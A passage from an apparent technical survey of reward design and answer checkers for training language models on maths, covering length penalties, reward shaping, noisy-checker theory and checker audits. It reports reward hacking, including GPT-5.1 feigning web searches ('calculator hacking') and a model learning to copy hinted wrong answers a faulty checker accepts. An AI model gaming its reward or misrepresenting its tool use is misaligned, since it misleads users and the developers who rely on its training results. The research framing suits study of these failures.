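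Integers are easy to parse, but the conversion can introduce new errors. The expression (6 + √20)/4 equals (3 + √5)/2, but the numbers in the first form add up to 30 and those in the second to 10, so the rewritten question has to specify the simplest form or the checker will reject correct work. A model that wrongly arrives at (2 + √5)/3 also gets 10 and earns the reward. Such coincidences are presumably rarer than the parsing failures that the conversion removes, but *DAPO* does not measure either.

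### Penalising long responses

*DAPO* rewards a correct answer with +1 and a wrong one with −1. After GRPO's normalisation, these rewards give the same advantages as 1 and 0. The scale matters only when the reward includes another term, and *DAPO* adds a length penalty.

Training systems cap the length of a response and cut off anything longer. A truncated response usually has no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. The team thought this was confusing the model. It first tried leaving truncated responses out of the update altogether, which helped. It then added a penalty that grows with length:

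| Length in tokens | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 16,384 | 0 |
| 16,384 to 20,480 | (16,384 − length) / 4,096 |
| Over 20,480 | −1 |

A correct response of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, because a correct response earns 0 even at the maximum length, while a short wrong one earns −1. In the DeepSeek example above, by contrast, a correct answer without tags earns the same as a wrong answer with them.

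The team added its techniques one after another and tested each version on the 2024 AIME, starting from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, each time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 30 |
| Truncated responses left out of the update | 36 |
| Larger updates allowed for unlikely tokens | 38 |
| Length penalty | 41 |
| Every token given equal weight, whatever the length of its response | 42 |
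| Problems that the model always or never solves removed from each batch | 50 |

The length penalty raised the score by three points, less than one problem on the 30-problem AIME. The team averaged the scores from 32 attempts at the test for each version, which reduces random variation in answering but not in training. *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that two training runs can sometimes differ by as much as 10 points, so no single row of the table is strong evidence by itself. The total gain of 20 points is harder to attribute to chance. The largest gain came from removing problems that produce no learning signal, which is a change to the choice of data more than to the reward.

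### Letting a language model compare the answers

For Seed1.5-Thinking, ByteDance used model-based checkers instead of writing rules for every way of expressing an answer. One of them, Seed-Verifier, takes the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and follows human-written principles to judge whether the two answers are mathematically equivalent. It returns yes or no.

Seed-Verifier was inconsistent. Given the equal answers 2¹⁹ and 524288, it sometimes returned yes and sometimes no, so ByteDance trained Seed-Thinking-Verifier, which writes out a detailed comparison before giving its verdict. The company treated checking as another verifiable task and trained the model on it alongside maths problems. On hand-labelled cases chosen because Seed-Verifier handled them unreliably, the new checker was right far more often. It needs a lot of computing power, which ByteDance accepted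 in return for reliable rewards. For Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI also tested a reward model that reasons before giving its verdict.

These choices seem to conflict with DeepSeek's warning that model-assigned rewards become easier to exploit as training goes on, and *DAPO* says that reward models usually suffer from reward hacking. But a checker that compares a response with a reference answer has a much narrower job than a reward model that scores helpfulness, and a fixed standard to apply. ByteDance accepted that policies could exploit loopholes in Seed-Verifier and expected its successor's written reasoning to make this harder. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a checker will resist exploitation, because the policy changes during training and may produce kinds of responses that the test didn't include.

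DeepSeek used a language-model judge in a way that avoids this problem. To prepare R1's supervised training data, it sampled many responses and kept the correct ones. It included some questions that its rules could not grade, and for these it asked DeepSeek-V3 to compare the responses with the reference answers. A mistake by the judge here lets a bad example into the dataset, but no policy is rewarded for finding more such mistakes.

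### What became common practice

The published designs compare as follows.

| Source | Correct / wrong | Added terms for checkable problems | What compares the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Tulu 3* | 10 / 0 | −10 if unfinished | Rules |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 1 / 0 | Format, later also language | Rules |
| *DAPO* | +1 / −1 | Up to −1 for length | Rules, integer answers only |
| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | Yes / no verdict | Reward model score on some of the data | Language model |

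Developers generally rewarded the final answer and gave no reward for individual steps. Filtering problems by difficulty also became common. Before and during training, ByteDance removed problems that its model always solved. Lambert lists a stricter precaution.

Work from 2026 still builds on these choices. *LoGRA* (2026), a paper on scaling up reinforcement learning for language models, trains on 7,500 problems from the *DAPO* team's integer dataset, and its checker gives no credit to answers it cannot parse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, divides checkers into symbolic ones such as exact answer matching, learned ones such as reward models, and hybrids that run a test first and then use a learned judge to assess style, explanation or safety. As research and teaching texts, they are a better guide to what researchers now take for granted than to what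 the largest companies do in private. Whether to compare answers with rules or models still seems unsettled, and both are in use.

### What developers leave out

Published training records are good evidence that a method can work at scale. Four developers, using different models, data and algorithms, got better maths results by rewarding correct answers, and R1-Zero's fivefold rise on the AIME is far too large to be noise. The records are much less useful for working out which part of a reward mattered, because large runs are expensive and developers seldom repeat one with a single rule changed.

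Developers' reports also leave things out. *DAPO* complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details of their training. Its initial run with GRPO scored 30 on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same starting model, and the team suspected that DeepSeek had omitted important details. Differences in data or settings could also explain the gap. Readers can't tell which explanation is right because DeepSeek did not release everything needed to repeat its run, and the reward formula alone is not enough to reproduce the result.

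Choosing what to publish can also make results look better than they are. Ai2 reported that it saved versions of its model throughout training and chose the final 8-billion-parameter model for its overall performance on MATH and an instruction-following test. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it hides any decline later in training. Developers also rarely publish runs that failed outright.

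OpenAI disclosed one failure in GPT-5.1, which it called "calculator hacking" internally. The model learned to open its browser tool, use it as a calculator, and behave as if it had searched the web. In a passage quoted by Jayjader, a commenter on the discussion network Lemmy, OpenAI traced this to a training bug that "inadvertently rewarded superficial web-tool use". The behaviour made up most of GPT-5.1's deception once the model was in use. OpenAI had been testing unreleased models for deception by having them write new replies to real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and checking those replies with automated monitors.

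The bug didn't involve checking maths answers, but it worked like a badly chosen term added to the reward. OpenAI presumably wanted the model to look things up when that would help, but the reward counted any use of the browser, so the model could earn it by doing arithmetic there. The same incentive led to the deception, although OpenAI's short explanation doesn't make clear whether the reward directly favoured giving the false impression of a search or the model learned to do so as a side effect. The explanation also omits the faulty rule and the size of the reward, which leaves other developers little to look for in their own code.

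## What theory predicts about added terms and faulty checkers

Researchers can rarely tell from training records how a single format bonus or a faulty checker affected the model. Mathematical models of training can predict some of these effects, but real runs only partly meet their assumptions.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Misleading bonuses were a problem in reinforcement learning long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university slides by Klassen (2016), gives a numerical example. Each move has a reward of −1, and arriving has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 and a step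 back loses 1. An agent that keeps going forward and back gains 1 per round trip, so with no time limit it can collect more than 100 without arriving.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the following bonus for a move from s to s′:

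F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, the same as without a bonus.

The same thing happens on any path, because the terms cancel. The agent gains a state's potential on arriving there and pays it back on leaving, so over a path from s₀ to s_N the bonuses add up to

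γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, every path from the same start gets the same total bonus. The agent can't change where it starts, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

Shaping can make an agent prefer a worse ending if final states have nonzero potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. Without discounting, the agent gets 1,000 for the first and 110 for the second, so it prefers the ending worth 0. Grześ had earlier suggested paying no bonus on the last move, but the states one step earlier could have the same difference in potential. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem, including when training cuts the episode off at a fixed length.

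The proof assumes a finite number of states and, when γ is 1, that every policy reaches an end state. A language model with a length limit meets both conditions. Its state is the problem plus the text written so far, each token is a move, and the finished response is the final state. A bonus of the safe form must therefore add up to the same amount for every response to a given problem. A developer who adds 0.1 to the reward when the model opens an answer box would have to subtract it when the response ends.

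A bonus that differs between two finished responses to the same problem can't have this form. DeepSeek's format reward, Ai2's penalty for unfinished responses and the length penalty in *DAPO* all differ in this way, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the task.

In maths problems, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a 0.1 bonus for tidy formatting can't lift a tidy wrong answer above an untidy correct one. The response with the highest reward is still correct, but it now has to be tidy too. A bonus above 1 would rank the tidy wrong answer above the untidy correct one.

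Even a small bonus can push a model in the wrong direction while it is still far from the best policy. If a correct answer earns 1 and tidy formatting adds 0.1, a model that solves 50% of its problems and always formats them tidily averages 0.6. A model that solves 55% but never formats them tidily averages 0.55, so the model that solves fewer problems gets the higher reward.

The safe form has little to offer when GRPO scores whole responses, because every response in the group gets the same total bonus and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Potentials help elsewhere by giving the agent credit before it reaches the goal, so a developer would have to reward the steps of a solution separately to benefit. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the reward an agent could expect from a state if it acted perfectly from then on. For a half-finished solution, this is the best chance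 of still reaching the right answer. A developer could add each change in an estimate of this chance to the model's reward, and the intermediate estimates would cancel in the total. If the developer instead added up scores for good steps, the model could increase its reward by writing more steps.

### Errors that strike at random

Added terms are deliberate, but a checker's mistakes also change the reward. The easiest mistakes to analyse are random ones, which depend only on whether the response is correct. Let a be the false positive rate, measured among wrong responses, and b the false negative rate, measured among correct ones. With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong response earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b. The difference between them is

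J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share s of a large group is correct, the mean is s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a, which simplifies to a + Js. Subtracting it leaves

correct response: (1 − b) − (a + Js) = J(1 − s)

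wrong response: a − (a + Js) = −Js

A perfect checker would give correct responses an advantage of 1 − s and incorrect ones −s, so random errors multiply the useful signal by J. The false positive rate also adds the same amount to every response's average reward, but this cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean.

A checker that accepts 2% of wrong answers (a = 0.02) and rejects 14% of correct ones (b = 0.14) has J = 0.84. It rejects correct answers at the same rate as the weaker rule-based maths checkers whose audits Gupta and Joshi summarise. If half the group is correct, correct responses earn 0.86 on average, wrong ones earn 0.02, and the mean is 0.44. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.42 and −0.42, which is 84% of the ±0.5 that a perfect checker would give.

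GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses becomes J/σ. σ hardly changes in this example, but it changes a lot on a problem that the model solves only 1% of the time. There, the checker correctly accepts 0.86% of all responses and wrongly accepts 1.98%, so about 70% of the responses it accepts are wrong. Correct responses still gain on average, because the checker accepts a far larger share of them than of wrong ones, but the gap is only about half of what a perfect checker would produce.

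Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such noise only slows learning or also changes where it ends. In their simplest model, every response to a problem is either good or bad, and p is the probability of a bad one. Under GRPO with learning rate η, p changes over time according to

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1, and more training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes how fast the model learns but not the final result, and that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker.

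The equation also fits the practice of training on problems of medium difficulty, because with a perfect checker, p changes fastest when the model solves a problem half the time.

The prediction assumes large groups, very small updates and no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, p settles where the penalty balances the reward. When the penalty is strong, the improvement over the starting point is proportional to J/σ, so a noisier checker generally lowers final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

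Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming, using Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 10,239 training problems. They ran each program against tests, then randomly flipped verdicts at controlled rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
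| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. At a J of −0.1, the model lost almost all its ability, even though the checker was only slightly worse than chance. The researchers suggest that a failing model may write responses that exceed the length limit. The training software marks these wrong, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

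The experiment gives less evidence about the eventual outcome. Every noisy run ended below the clean one, but 1,410 steps were too few to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Rad and colleagues leave the question open.

At a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives, and Rad and colleagues advise developers to treat them as especially dangerous. They connect this with their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas favour a checker that makes only false positives. Late in training, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the checker has no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if it has some.

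The start of training offers a better explanation. On a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, the checker with only false negatives accepts about 4% of responses, so σ is 0.19 and J/σ is about 1.6. The checker with only false positives accepts about 74%, so σ is 0.44 and J/σ is about 0.7. By the researchers' equation, the model should initially learn more than twice as fast with the false-negative checker. On a problem the model already solves 90% of the time, the order reverses. False positives at equal J may therefore be worse mainly for problems the model usually gets wrong, but the 1.4-point gap in one experiment is too small to be conclusive.

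A single J for a whole dataset can also hide problems on which the checker rewards wrong responses more often than correct ones. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response, so b is 1 and J equals −a. If one in ten wrong responses matches that reference answer, J is −0.1 on that problem.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found similar unevenness with programming tests that really were incomplete. Gaps in the tests let 8.82% of responses earn rewards, and close to half of these contained real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks. The training reward was 8.37 points higher than with repaired tests, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. Three unrelated models already wrote the same characteristic wrong programs before any training, so the faulty tests rewarded errors the models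 were already making.

### When a proxy can be hacked

The incomplete tests rewarded particular wrong programs again and again, so their errors were systematic ones, which a model can learn to cause.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined this danger in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call the reward used in training a proxy for the true reward. The two are hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

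They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen, no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards every room equally is safe when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because the robot would clean the attic and bedroom rather than only the kitchen. Leaving out a detail of the true reward is sometimes harmless, but it's hard to tell when without checking the numbers.

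The robot has only eight sets of rooms to choose from, so its policies form a finite list. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, some proxies are both safe and non-trivial. But if the list includes every policy that can choose at random with any probabilities, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

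A language model can shift its probabilities by tiny amounts, so this second case is closer to RLVR. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts one wrong response to one problem. A model that answers the problem correctly 50% of the time and otherwise writes rejected answers gets an average reward of 0.5. A model that answers correctly 40% of the time and writes the accepted wrong response 20% of the time gets 0.6. The less accurate model gets more reward, so one faulty verdict is enough to make the checker hackable. The 0.1 formatting bonus is also hackable, since it favours the tidy model that solves 50% of problems over the untidy one that solves 55%.

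Almost every real maths reward is hackable by this definition, so calling a reward hackable doesn't distinguish good checkers from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition to avoid assuming anything about the path training takes. They acknowledge that a hackable proxy may be safe if training optimises it only a little. They also cite earlier work that tested hand-written proxy rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

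*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as training that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In RLVR, the natural base policy would be the model before reinforcement learning. A run that raised the training reward by 20 points and real accuracy by 2 would not count as reward hacking, but a run that raised the reward and lowered accuracy would. This definition is easier to apply to an experiment, although it overlooks wasted training.

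### How accepted errors spread

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training increases the share of wrong responses among those the checker accepts. It assumes a fixed checker that never rejects a correct response, so every response is correct, wrong but accepted, or wrong and rejected. It also models training as a smooth path that follows the exact gradient of the reward, instead of the usual noisy steps.

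Training raises the share of responses that the checker accepts, A, but does not directly favour the correct ones. If h is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the model's true accuracy is A(1 − h). If A rises from 60% to 70% while h rises from 30% to 45%, the reward improves by 10 points but accuracy falls from 42% to 38.5%.

Two effects determine whether h grows. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, arises because accepted errors contribute more to the update the more often the model writes them. It never makes these errors less likely. The second, which they call leakage, comes from what correct responses and accepted errors have in common. An update that moves the model from rejected responses towards correct ones may also favour accepted errors, possibly even more than the correct responses, or it may make them less likely.

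To state the condition, write v_C, v_E and v_R for the gradients of the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Each is a direction in the space of the model's parameters, and a small step along it raises the probability of that group fastest. The share h grows exactly when

(v_E − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) + h ‖v_E − v_C‖² > 0

The first term is leakage and the second is hack bias. If leakage is negative, h has to pass a threshold before it grows. Past that threshold, growth tends to reinforce itself because a larger h increases hack bias. Growth can also stop, since the condition describes only one moment in training and the gradients change as the model does.

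In the simplest case, there is one response of each kind and training can adjust each one's score separately. The share of accepted errors then grows exactly when the model already writes the accepted error more often than the correct response. Suppose a model writes the correct response 30% of the time, the accepted error 40% and the rejected response 30%. The checker has no false negatives and accepts four-sevenths of wrong responses, so J is 0.43, and an analysis that assumes random checker errors would predict steady learning. But this checker accepts the same wrong response every time. As training removes the rejected response, the accepted error makes up more of the remaining wrong ones, so the false positive rate climbs and J falls towards zero.

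Moya and colleagues simulated this in a small artificial setting where they knew which responses were correct. The model started with two-thirds of its responses accepted. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, accuracy rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Changing only the features of the rejected responses also changed whether and when accuracy fell.

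They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to replace six digits by a given rule and write out a 12-digit answer. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint, a wrong answer with the correct last two digits, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test problems, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%.

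This shows that the effect can survive the noisy updates of ordinary training. It does not show how often the effect arises on its own, because the researchers first trained the model on examples that copied the hint. When reinforcement learning began, the model already copied the hint more often than it answered correctly.

### What the training log cannot show

A developer watching that run would have seen the reward climb to nearly 100%. Moya and colleagues proved that studying the training log more carefully would not have helped, even if it recorded every problem, response, verdict and update.

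Suppose a checker accepts two groups of responses during a training run, but only one group is correct. Whichever group that is, training starts from the same model, draws the same responses, gets the same verdicts and makes the same updates, so the log is identical. An automatic monitor that reads only the log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. The log would also be the same if both groups were correct, so the monitor can't reliably tell whether the checker accepted any errors.

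No adjustment to training based only on the log can solve the problem either. Any change that makes group Y less likely removes errors if one truth holds, but removes correct responses if the other does. The KL penalty has the same limitation because it contains no information about which direction is right.

The proof covers only methods with no other knowledge of the task. A mathematician could find the errors by reading the logged responses, but would be adding information about correctness that the checker never supplied. Similarly, a monitor that knows some arithmetic might catch many errors. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that works whatever the truth turns out to be.

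### Auditing a sample

The missing information can come from audits, in which a more reliable judge than the checker decides whether an accepted response is correct. Each audit rules out any hypothesis about which responses are correct if it conflicts with the verdict. Moya and colleagues use the audited errors to estimate which change in the model's parameters would make accepted errors more likely, then train the model in the opposite direction.

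Correct responses and accepted errors often share features, so this push can also suppress correct responses. The researchers therefore remove the part of the correction that would alter the growth of total acceptance. They assume the checker never rejects a correct response, so the accepted responses are all the correct ones plus the accepted errors. If the correction lowers the probability of accepted errors without changing total acceptance, it must raise the probability of correct responses by the same amount.

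Developers don't have to audit every accepted response. If they choose responses at random with a known probability and weight each error they find by the inverse of that probability, the estimate is right on average. For example, if they audit a quarter of the responses, they count each error four times. The estimate becomes noisier as audits become rarer, and it misses any kind of response that can't be selected.

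Moya and colleagues tried this on the digit task, starting from the same model each time.

| Training | Responses accepted | Responses correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| With all audited, simpler correction | 99.7% | 98.4% |
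| With a quarter audited, simpler correction | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing, and lowered accuracy by only two points. After five rounds, accuracy on a separate set of problems averaged 85.0% with the extra step that protects total acceptance and 65.6% with the simpler correction, which corrects for the errors without that step. The simpler correction did at least as well by the end, so the extra step mainly helped the model improve sooner.

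The formal guarantee requires audits that cover every error the model might write and the checker would accept, and a correction that stays strong enough throughout training. The experiment met neither condition exactly, so the guarantee does not fully cover its results. Its audits were also always right, because a program could compute the true answer. For real maths problems, an audit might need a stronger model or a person to read the working, and either can make mistakes.

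The assumption that the checker never rejects a correct response is the hardest to apply to maths, because rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Training then discourages those correct responses, so accuracy can fall even while accepted errors become rarer. To detect this loss, a developer would have to sample rejected responses as well as accepted ones. Estimating J also requires both samples, the accepted responses to measure false positives and the rejected ones to measure false negatives.

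## Audits of answer checkers

The formulas for J assume a checker's error rates are known. Researchers have measured those rates by running checkers on fixed sets of answers, without training a model. The studies differ mainly in how they determine which answers are correct.

### Rewriting an answer so that it stays correct

Xin, whose audit exposed the crashes on unreduced fractions, changed only how each reference answer was written, for instance by adding a full stop after 1/2. The answer is still correct, so any rejection is known to be a mistake. Adding 1 to the reference answer instead tests for false positives, because the new answer is certainly wrong.

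Xin applied 43 such changes to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Most of the answers came from datasets such as GSM8K and MATH, but 2,000 were synthetic because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real ones. Each checker's score covers only the forms it claims to handle.

| Checker | Correct rewrites counted | Accepted | Accepted, without synthetic answers |
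| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String normaliser derived from *DeepSeekMath* | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and SymPy tests | 31,266 | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The top of this range is partly due to the scoring rule. The string normaliser rejected all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 rewritten sets, but these rejections don't count against it because both forms are outside its stated scope. If they did count, it would have accepted about 87% of the same 31,266 rewrites, slightly fewer than the cascade. The bottom of the range is harder to discount. The two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites, so one library option can decide whether a correct answer earns the reward.

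Rewrites that changed only spaces or punctuation caused 93.0% of the false negatives in Math-Verify's default setting and 74.1% in its plain setting. Both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction when a full stop or line break followed it. About half of all the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, which inflates their share of the false negatives, but the default setting also rejected 37% of them and only about 3% of the others. Stray punctuation is much easier to fix than gaps in LaTeX parsing, which Hugging Face had blamed when one evaluation program failed to match about 6% of reference answers with themselves.

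These percentages don't measure how often a model in training would lose a reward. Xin points out that the different rewrites aren't equally common in real responses, and a model that puts its answer in a box will seldom put a full stop inside it.

The cascade accepted every correct rewrite it judged, and missed the others only because it crashed. Xin counted crashes separately because a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would otherwise seem to have no false positives. The distinction between a crash and a rejection would probably matter less in training, since a correct response is unlikely to be rewarded if the checker crashes on it.

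The cascade also produced the only false positives on answers that were off by one. Its numeric test accepts an answer a for a reference answer r when

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

The test allows an error of 0.0001 times the reference answer, so it accepts an answer that is off by one once the reference answer reaches 10,000. For a reference answer of 9,999, the allowance is 0.9999, which is just too small. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 with a reference answer below 10,000 and accepted the other 206. This threshold can't be seen from the average false positive rate of 16.0%.

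ModelScope's checker has the same tolerance, so it should make the same mistake. Tightening the tolerance to one in a million would still let off-by-one errors through on answers of a million or more. A checker could avoid the problem by requiring an exact match whenever the reference answer is a whole number. The error would reward ordinary slips, such as counting one item too many, but only on problems with large answers. AIME answers stop at 999, so they should be unaffected. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trains models against a checker that accepts approximate answers, with thresholds of 0.1 and 1.

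### Answers that models write

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested checkers on 8,000 responses from four models to maths problems. The problems came from four datasets, with 1,000 drawn from each. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing its answer with the reference answer. Two people checked 200 of these labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

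They report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. Recall is 1 − b in the notation used for J. All three rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 99% on every dataset. Their recall on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the four models, was lower:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
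| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

One rejected response gave an angle as 45° where the reference answer was π/4. Another gave n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the dataset had the symbol for "n choose 4". These mismatches are harder to fix than a stray full stop because the checker has to interpret the notation, and for the angle it may also have to use the question. Most of the four datasets were also selected to be easy for rules to check. Gupta and Joshi report that the recall of rule-based checkers falls to between 35% and 58% on general science questions.

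Math-Verify's recall averaged about 92% on the two DeepSeek models that write long reasoning and was higher on the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues think this is because only strong models solve the problems with complicated answers, which rule-based checkers handle worst. The models also differ in style, so comparing four of them can't establish the cause. If the explanation is right, a rule-based checker will reject a larger share of correct answers as training improves the model.

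The team then gave the responses that Math-Verify had rejected to language models. The best, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for checking, recovered 86% of the correct responses, and 90% of those it accepted were correct. A Qwen model of the same size without that training recovered 54%, with 66% precision. Because the second stage can only add acceptances, it lowers the false negative rate and can only raise the false positive rate. On Skywork-OR1, adding the best model raised recall from 87.7% to 97.6% and lowered precision from 98.8% to 98.0%. Huang and colleagues describe the combined precision as above 98% throughout, but in their results it drops to about 95% on Skywork-OR1 with some weaker models.

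### How many rejected responses were correct

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined only responses that a checker had rejected. They had a model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models re-examined these, and the team counted a response as correct only if both judged it correct. By this test, 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual review of 200 of them found one mistake.

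The 38.5% is a share of rejections, whereas the false negative rate is a share of correct responses. Suppose a checker rejects 14% of correct responses and never accepts a wrong one. If a model gets 50 of 100 responses right, the checker rejects 7 correct responses and 50 wrong ones, so 12% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model gets 90 right, the checker rejects about 13 correct responses and 10 wrong ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes, although its false negative rate is still 14%.

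Words in the response or the reference answer were the most common cause of these false negatives. Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as when the response gives an interval and the dataset has an inequality. The rate of false negatives was highest, at over 50%, in a set of Chinese school problems.

Xu and colleagues also re-examined responses during GRPO training with groups of eight. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked all eight responses wrong for about 50% of problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. On the 15% of problems where they differed, the model being trained had solved the problem at least once but got no credit, so the group produced no update.

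Their remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks every response that Prime Verifier rejects. It adds about 6% overhead to training. The team trained two models with and without it and tested them on four benchmarks. One benchmark, HardVerify-Math, has 250 problems that the team picked because their answers are hard to check.

| Starting model | Test | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV |
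| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of the other three | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of the other three | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Across all four tests, the average gain was 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other, and most of it came from HardVerify-Math. The training problems were also a favourable choice, because the team sampled them from problems where Prime Verifier had produced false negatives. Gupta and Joshi add that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. The results show that better recall helps on problems where recall was poor, but they give little evidence about problems with plain numerical answers.

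In a third run, models trained only on easy-to-check problems scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, lower than models trained on harder-to-check problems, even those trained with Prime Verifier alone. Half of HardVerify-Math comes from the same collection as the harder-to-check training problems, which may explain some of the difference.

### Language models on hard cases

*VerifyBench* (2025) is a benchmark for checkers that compare answers with a reference answer. Its answers include numbers, expressions, multiple-choice letters and text, and it has a harder version called VerifyBench-Hard. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) tested a range of language models as checkers on both versions. GPT-4o scored 96.0% on the ordinary version and 84.6% on the hard one, OpenAI's o3 scored 96.1% and 88.7%, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 94.8% and 77.2%.

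Feng and colleagues collected about 63,000 cases on which existing model-based checkers disagreed and found that the largest group of failures came from faulty calculation. Checking an answer may require comparing two matrices with hundreds of entries or substituting a physical constant into a formula. They therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter checker that can run Python code before giving its verdict. It scored 91.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, higher than every larger model in the comparison.

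An accuracy score doesn't show whether a checker tends to reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones, but Gupta and Joshi collect some figures that do. On a 500-problem test from MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, for a J (1 minus the two error rates) of 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, for a J of 0.50. But model-based checkers don't always lean towards accepting. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

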